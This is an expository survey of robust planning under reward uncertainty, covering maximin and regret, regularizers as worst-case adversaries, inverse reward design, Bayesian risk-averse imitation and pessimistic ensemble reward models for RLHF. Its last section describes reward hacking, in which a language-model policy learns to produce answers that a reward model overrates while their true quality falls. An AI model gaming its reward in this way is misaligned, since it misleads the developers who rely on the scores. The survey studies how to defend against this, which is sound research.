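Designers often have more reason to doubt the reward than the dynamics. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a reward function, unlike transitions, can rarely be observed directly. Designers have to get it from people, who find it hard to put precise numbers on their preferences.

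Uncertainty about rewards is also mathematically easier to handle than uncertainty about dynamics. For a fixed policy, changing the transition function changes where the agent goes, while changing the reward function changes only how its route is scored. The policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves that if ℛ is closed, bounded and convex, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, even without rectangularity.

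### Two goals in one set

Suppose that the river agent is a planner, and that its set of possible goals contains both "reach the coin" and "reach the far end". At deployment, the coin is on the near bank. Picking it up is worth 10 under the first goal and 0 under the second, while taking the detour is worth −2 under the first and 8 under the second. If the agent picks up the coin with probability x, its expected return is 12x − 2 under the first goal and 8 − 8x under the second. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at x = 1/2, which guarantees an expected return of 4. Without randomizing, the agent could guarantee only 0, by always picking up the coin.

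Minimax regret instead gives x = 0.6. The agent's regret is 12(1 − x) if the goal is the coin and 8x if it is the far end. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at 4.8. The result favors the coin because wrongly leaving it behind loses 12, compared with 8 for wrongly taking it.

A designer who wants the coin therefore gets an average of 4 from maximin and 5.2 from minimax regret, compared with −2 from an agent certain of the proxy. The first two figures are averages because those agents choose at random whether to take the coin in each episode. An agent that could assign probabilities to the two goals would not need to randomize. It would always take the coin if the probability that the coin is the goal were above 0.4.

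Under either rule, this caution depends on somebody having thought to include the coin goal in the set.

### Penalties that act like pessimism

Few agents solve the maximin problem explicitly, but many train with a regularizer that has the same effect. A regularizer is a term in the training objective that penalizes the policy for some property of its action probabilities, such as being too predictable. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove that planning for the worst reward function near a nominal one is the same as planning with the nominal reward function and a regularizer.

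In a single state, the expected reward is the sum of π(a)r(a) over the actions a. Suppose the adversary may change the rewards in that state as long as the squares of the changes sum to no more than α². It can reduce the expected reward most by lowering each action's reward in proportion to the action's probability. The reduction is then α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The agent can subtract α‖π‖ in every state instead of searching for the worst reward.

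The penalty is smaller for policies that spread their choices across actions, since ‖π‖ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that splits its choices evenly between two. If two actions have nominal rewards of 10 and 9, and α is 4, always taking the better one guarantees a reward of 6, while choosing each half the time guarantees 6.67.

Uncertainty about transitions adds a second term, proportional to γ‖V‖‖π‖, where V is the value function, because the effect of a wrong transition depends on the value of the state it leads to. Using the penalties instead of computing the equivalent worst case explicitly saves a lot of computation. In a later version of the work, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in a small grid in 0.02 seconds with the penalties and in 54.8 seconds with an explicit worst case, and got the same values.

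Their adversary has a separate budget for each state, whereas Gadot and colleagues give theirs a single budget for the whole problem. The penalty then depends on how often the policy visits each state and action, so the agent also spreads its visits over the environment. Pessimism about rewards changes behavior only if some policies are more exposed to error than others. It has no effect in one of Gadot and colleagues' cases, where every reward may be wrong by up to α, independently of the rest. The worst case then subtracts α at every step whatever the agent does, so in a task that never ends, all policies lose the same amount and the ordinary optimum is still the best choice.

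### What entropy and KL penalties protect against

Two regularizers are especially common. An entropy term favors randomness, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy π₀. (KL divergence is another name for relative entropy.) Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which reward errors a KL penalty of strength 1/β covers. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the nominal reward overstates the true reward of action a. The penalty covers every error that satisfies, in each state,

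Σ over a of π₀(a) exp(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1

For any such error, the policy's true expected return is at least its penalized score under the nominal reward. Entropy corresponds to a reference policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.

The condition is restrictive. No single term can exceed 1, so the nominal reward can overstate an action's true reward by at most (1/β) ln(1/π₀(a)). With β = 1, this limit is 4.6 for an action that the reference policy takes 1% of the time and 0.01 for one it takes 99% of the time. The true reward, averaged over the reference policy's choices, must also be at least as high as the nominal reward, so any overstatements must be offset by understatements. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a nominal reward function that overstates every action's reward.

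The worst case is also not necessarily the error a designer fears. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent in a grid where it received a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the worst-case change lowered the reward for moving toward the pill and raised the reward for moving toward the water. By contrast, the danger in the lava example from *Inverse Reward Design* was that deadly terrain might look harmless.

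The river example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose the designer mistakenly writes the far-end reward, the reference policy picks each plan half the time, and β is 0.1. Treated as a single choice, the penalized policy takes the detour 69% of the time. Its penalized score is 4.78, but its true return, with the coin as the goal, is 1.72. The designer's reward is 10 too high for the detour and 10 too low for the coin, and ½e^(10β) + ½e^(−10β) is above 1 for every positive β, so the true reward is outside the protected set at any penalty strength. The penalty still helped, since an unpenalized agent would have scored −2. But it helped by pulling the policy toward a reference that scores 4, and it could have done harm with a worse reference.

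Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove a more general version of the equivalence. A policy trained with any convex penalty is also optimal for some worst-case reward function, chosen by an imaginary adversary that is penalized for departing from the given reward. With an entropy term, the adversary's penalty rises steeply as it moves away from that reward. Derman and colleagues add that the reward sets corresponding to the entropy and KL penalties depend on the policy itself, so they are not a fixed list of goals the designer considers possible. These penalties are best understood as protection against certain errors around the given reward, and they don't make an agent consider a different goal.

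### Outcomes worth zero

Making the set as wide as possible can leave the agent with nothing to aim for. Suppose the set contains a reward function R and its negation −R. A policy with expected return v under R has −v under −R, so its worst case is −|v|. Maximin therefore favors policies with an expected return of 0, which is the best the agent can guarantee. If the river agent doesn't know whether the coin goal or its exact opposite is correct, it can average 0 under both by picking up the coin one time in six and otherwise taking the detour, but it would do just as well by standing still.

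Which outcomes are worth zero is usually an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote the reward. The far-end goal could give 10 for success and 0 for failure, or 0 for success and −10 for failure, and an agent with only that goal would behave the same way. In the second version, the detour is worth −2 under both goals, while picking up the coin is worth −10 under the far-end goal. Any chance of picking up the coin therefore makes the worst case worse, so a maximin agent that considers both goals always takes the detour. Its probability of picking up the coin falls from 1/2 to 0, although neither goal's ranking of the plans has changed. Minimax regret still gives a probability of 0.6, because the added constant cancels when one return is subtracted from another.

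Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when planning for the lava world. Their robot considers a sample of reward functions that are plausible given the one the designer wrote, and each is a weighted sum of features of the terrain. Moving the zero point of the features shifts each candidate reward by a different amount. If the robot has two actions and the features of one are all set to 0, that action is worth 0 under every candidate. The robot will choose that action unless the other is better under every candidate.

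Their remedy is to measure rewards relative to a reference outcome, and they tried three:

- The initial state. A robot that is very unsure of the rewards will then try to stay where it is.
- The average features of its behavior in the training environment. When in doubt, the robot will try to reproduce what it would have experienced there.
- A measure of the total reward available under each candidate. The robot then looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives whichever candidate is right.

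In a preliminary comparison, the training reference worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route even with lava present. They expect the best reference to vary with the situation. In the river example, using either the initial state or the training behavior as the reference brings the probability of picking up the coin back to 1/2, regardless of how the designer scores the goal at the far end.

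But a reference outcome doesn't set the scale of the rewards. If the designer measured the far-end goal in units half as large, so that the detour was worth 16, maximin would pick up the coin with probability 0.64 and minimax regret with probability 0.43. The probabilities move in opposite directions because maximin gives priority to the goal that is faring worst, while minimax regret gives priority to the one with the most at stake. Someone still has to decide how much success at one goal is worth in terms of the other.

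### One worst case for each step or for the whole route

The planner must also decide how often the adversary may change its mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define two versions, for a route through states s₁, s₂ and so on:

- Whole-trajectory: choose the route that maximizes min over i of Σ over t of Rᵢ(sₜ).
- Per-step: choose the route that maximizes Σ over t of min over i of Rᵢ(sₜ).

The per-step version is more cautious because a different reward function can be the worst at each step. Suppose a route crosses a patch of red ground and a patch of blue, and exactly one color is harmful, with a penalty of 5. The total penalty for the route is 5 whichever color it is. A per-step planner counts both patches as harmful, even though its own assumptions rule that out, so it calculates a total penalty of 10 and would choose a detour with a penalty of 7.

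The same thing happens when a robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in each state. Gadot and colleagues prove that if the rewards in different states are linked, this procedure solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. In a large environment, that set can be much bigger than the original. Planning for whole trajectories avoids the extra caution, but the problem is then no longer an ordinary MDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest solving it by linear programming.

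In their preliminary comparison, though, the per-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect this was because the robot had only a limited sample of reward functions. The whole-trajectory minimum works well only if a single sampled function gives a bad enough score to every kind of dangerous terrain at once. With per-step minima, different sampled functions can penalize different kinds of dangerous terrain. If this explanation is right, the extra caution made up for gaps in the sample, and a better sample would reduce the advantage.

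### Apprenticeship as a game

An expert's behavior can serve as the reference outcome. In apprenticeship learning, an agent watches an expert act in an environment whose reward function it doesn't know. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated this as a game against the worst reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w that are never negative and add up to 1. If μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π, and μ(E) does the same for the expert, the apprentice solves

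max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(E)]

The value of this game is never negative. By the minimax theorem, the value would be the same if the adversary chose w first and the apprentice then picked the best policy for that w, which is at least as good as the expert's. The apprentice can therefore match the expert without knowing the weights. It can do better if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

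The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. After the last round, the apprentice picks one of these policies at random and follows it. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's earlier method for matching the expert's features.

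| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game against the worst reward | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game against the worst reward | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The apprentice could ignore this behavior because the designer had encoded in the signs of the features that collisions are bad and speed is good. With no expert, it learned to drive as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road.

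If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negation. When every feature has its negation in the set, the value of the game is exactly 0, and the apprentice copies the expert. This is the earlier problem of a reward and its negation, except that here a value of zero means matching the expert, so whether the fallback is safe depends on the expert.

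*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the guarantee fails if the true cost function is outside the class the designer assumed. Under Syed and Schapire's bound, the guarantee can drop by 2ε/(1 − γ) if the best weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by up to ε in some state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can lower the guaranteed total return by 2.

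### Which rewards are worth knowing

Regan and Boutilier prefer regret to maximin when the reward is uncertain, because regret ignores losses that no policy could have avoided. They assume the designer can give upper and lower bounds for each reward, and they compute the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin. Maximin can be solved one step at a time, but solving for regret this way would let the adversary set the rewards independently at each step, which Regan and Boutilier consider too much power. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) calls one approximation, which adds up regret state by state, myopic because it compares only the actions available in each state. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) notes that finding the exact policy is intractable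 in general. Regan and Boutilier's exact method was practical only for small problems, but a simpler approximation had an average error well under 10%.

They then used the regret calculation to choose questions for the designer. Each question has the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the current bounds. The program picks rewards that have wide bounds and that would often be collected by the current policy or by the rival policy that causes its regret. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About two thirds of the original uncertainty remained, but it no longer affected which policy was best.

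Throughout the questioning, the regret-based policies were much closer to optimal under the true reward than the maximin policies. After the early stages, they also had better worst-case values, even though maximin optimizes worst-case value. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the more informative questions produced by using regret. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, the regret-based program asked about 12% of the rewards, while the maximin program asked about 68%.

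A designer who can't answer so many questions may still have some idea of which rewards are likely. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) objects that a purely adversarial planner will avoid an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it might be lava, which makes little sense for a vacuum cleaner. The paper recommends a compromise between the average return and the conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. This lets an engineer make a car more cautious than a vacuum cleaner, but it requires probabilities for the reward functions in the set.

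## Inferring a cautious reward from a designer or a demonstrator

A planner that balances its average return against its worst cases needs a probability for each reward function it considers. One source of evidence is the reward function the designer wrote. In inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the planner infers what the designer wants from that function and the environments the designer had in mind.

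In one example, an engineer named Alice tested her robot on grass and dirt, so her reward function shows only what she wanted there. The robot can't conclude that she is indifferent to lava, because a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior in all her tests.

### The written reward as evidence

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behavior she likes in the training environment. Suppose that every reward function is a weighted sum of features. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w a candidate for the weights she intended, and φ̃ the average feature totals that the robot would collect in training if it followed w̃. That behavior is worth w·φ̃ to her if w is what she intended. The probability that she would write w̃ is then

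P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. At β = 0 she picks a function at random, and at very high values she almost always picks one of the best. The normalizing constant Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every function she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each candidate after the robot has seen w̃:

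P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the candidate's prior probability.

For example, suppose the training map has a dirt path and a shortcut over grass, and Alice could have written either of two reward functions, one leading to each route. She wrote the one that leads to the path. The path is worth 8 to her either way, and the shortcut is worth 5 if she dislikes grass and 9 if she doesn't mind it. With β = 1, the probability of her choice is e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵) = 0.95 if she dislikes grass and e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁹) = 0.27 if she doesn't. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the robot should now be 78% sure that she dislikes grass.

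The numerators are the same, so all the evidence comes from Z, which compares what Alice wrote with what she could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken this to conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

If we split each candidate into versions that value lava at −100, 0 and 100, the three versions of each candidate have the same likelihood, since no training route crosses lava. The robot learns about grass but stays as unsure about lava as before.

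In realistic problems Z is very hard to compute. The weights can take infinitely many values, so the sum becomes an integral over all the reward functions Alice might have written. For each one, the robot must solve a planning problem to find out how it would have behaved under it. Z also depends on w, so it doesn't cancel when the robot compares candidate values of w.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they replace the integral with a sum over a random sample of reward functions. In the second, they compute how the robot would behave in training under the written reward, treat this behavior as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and apply inverse reinforcement learning to those demonstrations.

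### Lavaland

They tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world where each square is dirt, grass, lava or a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning, and counted the runs in which each robot entered lava.

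In two of the conditions, the robot had features that identified the terrain. In the first, one feature標 identified lava, which never appeared in training, so its weight in the written reward carried no information about what the designer wanted. In the second, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. Reward functions based on either sensor explain the training behavior equally well, so a cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors recognize. In both conditions, the cautious robots avoided lava more reliably than the robot that took the written reward literally.

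In the other two conditions, the robot saw no terrain features, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer valued target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot about lava. When the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to 1,000 sample observations, the results were much like those with terrain features, even though the robot had no built-in concept of lava.

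The task was much harder for every method when the reward depended on a classifier that labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The inference also used only these labels, which left out much of the evidence that lava was unusual. This setup, where the method was weakest, is closer to how Alice built her reward in the story that motivated the method.

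### Why inference needs a cautious planner

Inference alone would not keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot maximizes its expected reward over the posterior, the value of a route with features φ is

E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ

This is the route's value under the average weights, so the robot plans as if those weights were the true ones. If lava is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or 100, its average value is 0, and the robot will cross it to save one step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with the worst-case planning described in the previous section.

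Averaging can still help when the average favors a different plan from the written reward. Suppose the river designer wrote the far-end reward while the coin was always at the far end. The far-end goal and the coin goal explain this choice equally well, so if they were equally likely before, they still are. A planner that only averages will then pick up the coin on the near bank, since a probability of 0.4 for the coin goal is enough to favor that plan.

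### Balancing the average and the worst cases

Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), the compromise that Brown and colleagues recommend, can use a posterior from inverse reward design or from demonstrations. It chooses the policy π that maximizes

λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, and ψ measures how well the policy does under R. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst cases. At λ = 1 the objective is the average of ψ over the whole posterior, and at λ = 0 it is the CVaR. If the states and actions are finite and the dynamics are known, the problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

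*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of λ with a robot that can cross a gray patch, which is probably harmless but might conceal mud or holes. The patch changes the reward by −500 or −40, each with probability 0.05, or by 0, 40 or 50, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The average effect is 5, but the average over the worst 10% of cases is −270. The robot gives the first average weight λ and the second weight 1 − λ. If going around carried no penalty, it should cross only if 5λ − 270(1 − λ) is positive, which requires λ to be above 0.98. In the experiment, where going around made the trip longer, the trained robot cut straight across at high values of λ, partly avoided the patch at 0.45 and avoided it almost entirely at low values.

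Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with a maximin method and a risk-neutral one on a small grid of red and white squares. The maximin method, LPAL, uses linear programming to solve a version of Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship game. The risk-neutral method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, matches the demonstrator's features while keeping its actions as random as possible. The only demonstration reached the exit using only white squares and left part of the grid unvisited, so it didn't reveal how bad red squares were.

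The maximin policy avoided red squares but wandered before reaching the exit, because it also tried to reproduce the demonstrator's exact feature totals. The risk-neutral policy sometimes crossed red squares and sometimes moved away from the exit. BROIL did better than both policies on average return and on the worst 5% of cases. However, Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the posterior, not against a known true reward. BROIL directly optimizes those scores, so the comparison favors it.

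The result also depended on ψ. The most cautious policy avoided red entirely when ψ was the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, but even the most cautious policy took a shortcut through one red square when ψ was the return alone. It did so because white squares might also carry a penalty, and the longer route used more of them.

Javed and colleagues extended the method to continuous movements and unknown dynamics, and tested it against true rewards or known hazards. In one task, a robot arm learned from five comparisons between demonstrations that never entered one region of the tabletop. In the test, this region sometimes lay between the arm and its target. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, that the arm spent in the region and at the target.

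| What the policy maximizes | Steps in the unfamiliar region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Average and worst cases, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Both the most likely and the average reward happened to give the region a positive weight, although the demonstrations contained no information about it. The cautious policy avoided the region and lost nothing by doing so. Results varied widely between episodes, and the researchers trained each method only three times. Training could also become unstable when λ was close to 0. In the gray-patch task, the policy trained at λ = 0 did worse than the one at 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases.

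Caution helped much less in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on 100 random grids and scaled returns so that 0 was a random policy and 100 the best possible one. With a nearly exact posterior, optimizing for the worst 10% of cases raised the average return in those cases only from 59.9 to 62.1, and the return under the true reward barely changed, from 75.4 to 75.8. With the paper's own faster approximation, caution raised the worst-case average from 49.0 to 49.7 but lowered the return under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. Rewards in these grids came from a bell curve and included nothing like a rare patch worth −500, and caution probably helps mainly where such disasters are possible.

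### What can go wrong

A cautious planner avoids whatever it doesn't know, including things its designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. In the random grids, the policy that was best under the true reward averaged −4.1 in the worst 10% of posterior cases, because it freely entered squares that the demonstrations had left uncertain. A planner optimizing only for those cases would therefore have rejected the best policy.

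More seriously, the robot may be confident and wrong. Bayesian inference can't find a reward function to which its prior gives zero probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would represent what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulation in which the true reward depended on combinations of features. A learner that assumed a simple weighted sum became nearly certain of its answer but performed badly in new environments. Cautious planning offers little protection in such a case because it depends on the learner being uncertain.

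An approximate posterior can create the same false confidence even if the set of candidate rewards is adequate. In Bajgar and colleagues' tests on random grids, the 90% intervals from AVRIL, an earlier fast method, contained the true reward only 52% of the time. The newer method's intervals contained it 90% of the time.

A wrong model of the human can also cause errors. In the grass example, raising β from 1 to 5 raises the robot's confidence that Alice dislikes grass from 78% to over 99%. If she chose the path only because she hadn't noticed the shortcut, the robot would be almost certain of a preference she doesn't have. To test the effect of wrong values of β, Bajgar and colleagues simulated experts at four levels of reliability and had the learner assume each level in turn. Slightly underestimating the expert's reliability was generally safer than overestimating it. With very few demonstrations,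 underestimating it even worked better than using the correct value.

No value of β corrects a systematic bias. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats errors as independent and random, whereas people tend to repeat their mistakes. The robot must also know which environments the designer considered. If it wrongly believed that Alice had tested it near lava, it would take her failure to penalize lava as evidence that lava was harmless.

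### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be central to fixing wrong rewards. Mindermann and colleagues developed this idea, using the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice prefers cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the right ticket in training, a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. Her final choice can be used in inverse reward design to infer only that the $7 flight was the best one available.

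The program could learn more by asking Alice to compare two inferior options. It offers her two reward functions that both ignore layovers, one of which would buy an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight. She picks the first, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight. The program selects questions by their expected information gain, which is high when it can't predict the answer but Alice would be sure of it.

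In simulations with 20 features, asking designers to choose from small sets of reward functions led to better decisions in new environments than asking them to choose from all the functions at once. This advantage appeared after as few as five questions. The designers were simulated, and real ones might find it hard to compare two kinds of bad behavior. Mindermann and colleagues also concede that questions about the training environment can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent there, such as lava.

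In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, and the robot infers a single intended reward that explains them all. It treats the functions as independent evidence and multiplies their likelihoods. This is convenient, but if the designer overlooks the same thing every time, the robot would be too confident in its inferred reward.

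In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot keeps asking questions after deployment. It groups the environments it meets into batches, asks about each batch and plans cautiously in the meantime. The robot needed about 40 simulated answers to reach optimal performance when later batches introduced new features, and at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Before it had learned enough, the cautious robot tended to stay near its starting point and ignore its goal, which Liampas calls blindness to success.

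A learner can ask an expert for more demonstrations, instead of asking about reward functions, and choose where they start. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first guarantee for this approach with experts who make mistakes. The learner seeks a policy whose regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Until some policy meets this standard, a demonstration from at least one state is expected to provide at least a fixed amount of information. Because the initial uncertainty is finite, the learner must eventually succeed.

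The guarantee is too loose for planning how many demonstrations to collect. For a grid with 100 states, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε and δ both 0.1, the formula permits more than a trillion demonstrations. In practice, a version of the method that prioritizes frequently visited states met the standard on a 100-state grid within 50 single-action demonstrations. The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows β and the dynamics, and any error in the posterior carries over to it.

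How much the learner learns depends heavily on which demonstrations it asks for. An older method asks for them where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One test grid had mud, water and lava, whose penalties the learner didn't know, and a "jail" that no action could leave. The expert acted at random in the jail, so the older method asked about it every time and learned nothing useful. The new method found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

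These experiments used small grids, but a 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues allows similar questioning in larger environments. In a simulated moon landing, a learner that used this method to choose its questions did much better than one that asked at random. The method also learned to play two Atari games from screen pixels and 20 demonstrations, about as well as a leading method that doesn't measure uncertainty. The researchers again had to supply β, and the demonstrations came from trained programs whose mistakes followed the assumed model exactly.

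## Pessimistic reward models for language models

The methods in the previous section keep a distribution over possible reward functions, but developers of language models usually fit a single reward function to people's judgments. They then train a policy against it for thousands of steps, during which the policy can learn to produce answers that the function scores too highly. A pessimistic reward model lowers an answer's score when there is reason to doubt that the score is accurate.

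Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model r to the replies. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))), so a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance that the person picks y₁. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy π to maximize

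E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, π₀ is the model from the first stage, and β is now the strength of the KL penalty. Best-of-N selection is a simpler alternative that leaves the policy unchanged. It samples N answers, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one.

Either method can optimize the score too much. At first, answers with higher scores really are better. With more training, or a larger N, high scores increasingly come from errors in the reward model, and the answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this reward overoptimization or reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports training runs in which the policy's own objective kept improving while a larger reward model, used only for evaluation, gave the policy's answers lower scores.

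The KL penalty limits the damage, but how much depends heavily on its strength, β. The policy that maximizes the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, the answer's odds against a correctly rated one are multiplied by exp(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting loss of true reward depends on this exponential factor.

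### Why the dynamics drop out

A robust MDP would offer no protection here. When a language model writes a single answer, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The next state is the old text with the token added, as *SeeUPO* (2026) sets out. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) treats the whole answer as one action that ends the episode, which is just as predictable. Either way, the uncertainty set contains only one transition function, so taking the worst case over it changes nothing.

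The dynamics become uncertain again when the model works as an agent. If it calls a search engine or asks the user a question, the next state includes a reply that the model didn't write. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore treats token generation as deterministic and tool calls as random. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that the deterministic assumption is sufficient for tasks without interaction but doesn't hold for such agents. An agent that books travel might need to plan for a payment page that times out after charging the card. A pessimistic reward model could lower the score of that outcome, but the agent would still need to predict that it might happen.

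### One formula for several kinds of caution

Developers often look for weaknesses in a reward model by training an ensemble of reward models with different data or random seeds and comparing their scores. They then need a rule for combining the scores. Common choices are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive all three rules from one worst-case problem in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*.

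Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a given answer. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability. An adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward low, but pays for departing from p:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }

Setting the derivative with respect to Q(r) to zero, while requiring that Q sums to 1, gives

r + β(log Q(r) − log p(r)) = constant

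The adversary's best choice of Q(r) is therefore proportional to p(r) exp(−r/β), which shifts probability toward low scores. When we put this Q back into the problem, the expected rewards cancel and only the normalizing constant remains:

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This is the effective reward, and training uses it in place of r. If β is very large, the adversary can hardly afford to change p, so r̃ approaches the mean. If β is close to 0, changes cost almost nothing. The adversary then puts all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. Between these extremes, a series expansion begins

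r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + …

where μ is the mean of the scores and σ² their variance. The remaining terms vanish if the scores follow a bell curve, so in that case the variance penalty is exact.

Suppose that eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. With β = 1,

r̃ = −log(0.8e⁻¹ + 0.2e) = −log 0.838 ≈ 0.18

| Rule | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
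| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Effective reward | −0.84 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Mean minus σ²/(2β) | −2.6 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two dissenting models from 20% to 65%. If all ten models gave a rival answer a reward of 0.5, the disputed answer would still have the higher mean reward, but the rival would have the higher effective reward.

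At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives −2.6, although no model scored the answer below −1. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify that value. They still recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles, because the later terms of the series are even harder to estimate than the variance. With five models, the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

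For simplicity, the adversary and the policy's KL penalty use the same β, although a developer could set the two separately. With a shared β, a weaker KL penalty makes the policy more sensitive to reward errors but, conveniently, also makes the effective reward more cautious.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lower score. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation, with no adversary, of the score +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean and is 0.81 in the example. The reason to use the pessimistic version is the expectation that optimization will favor whatever the reward model overrates.

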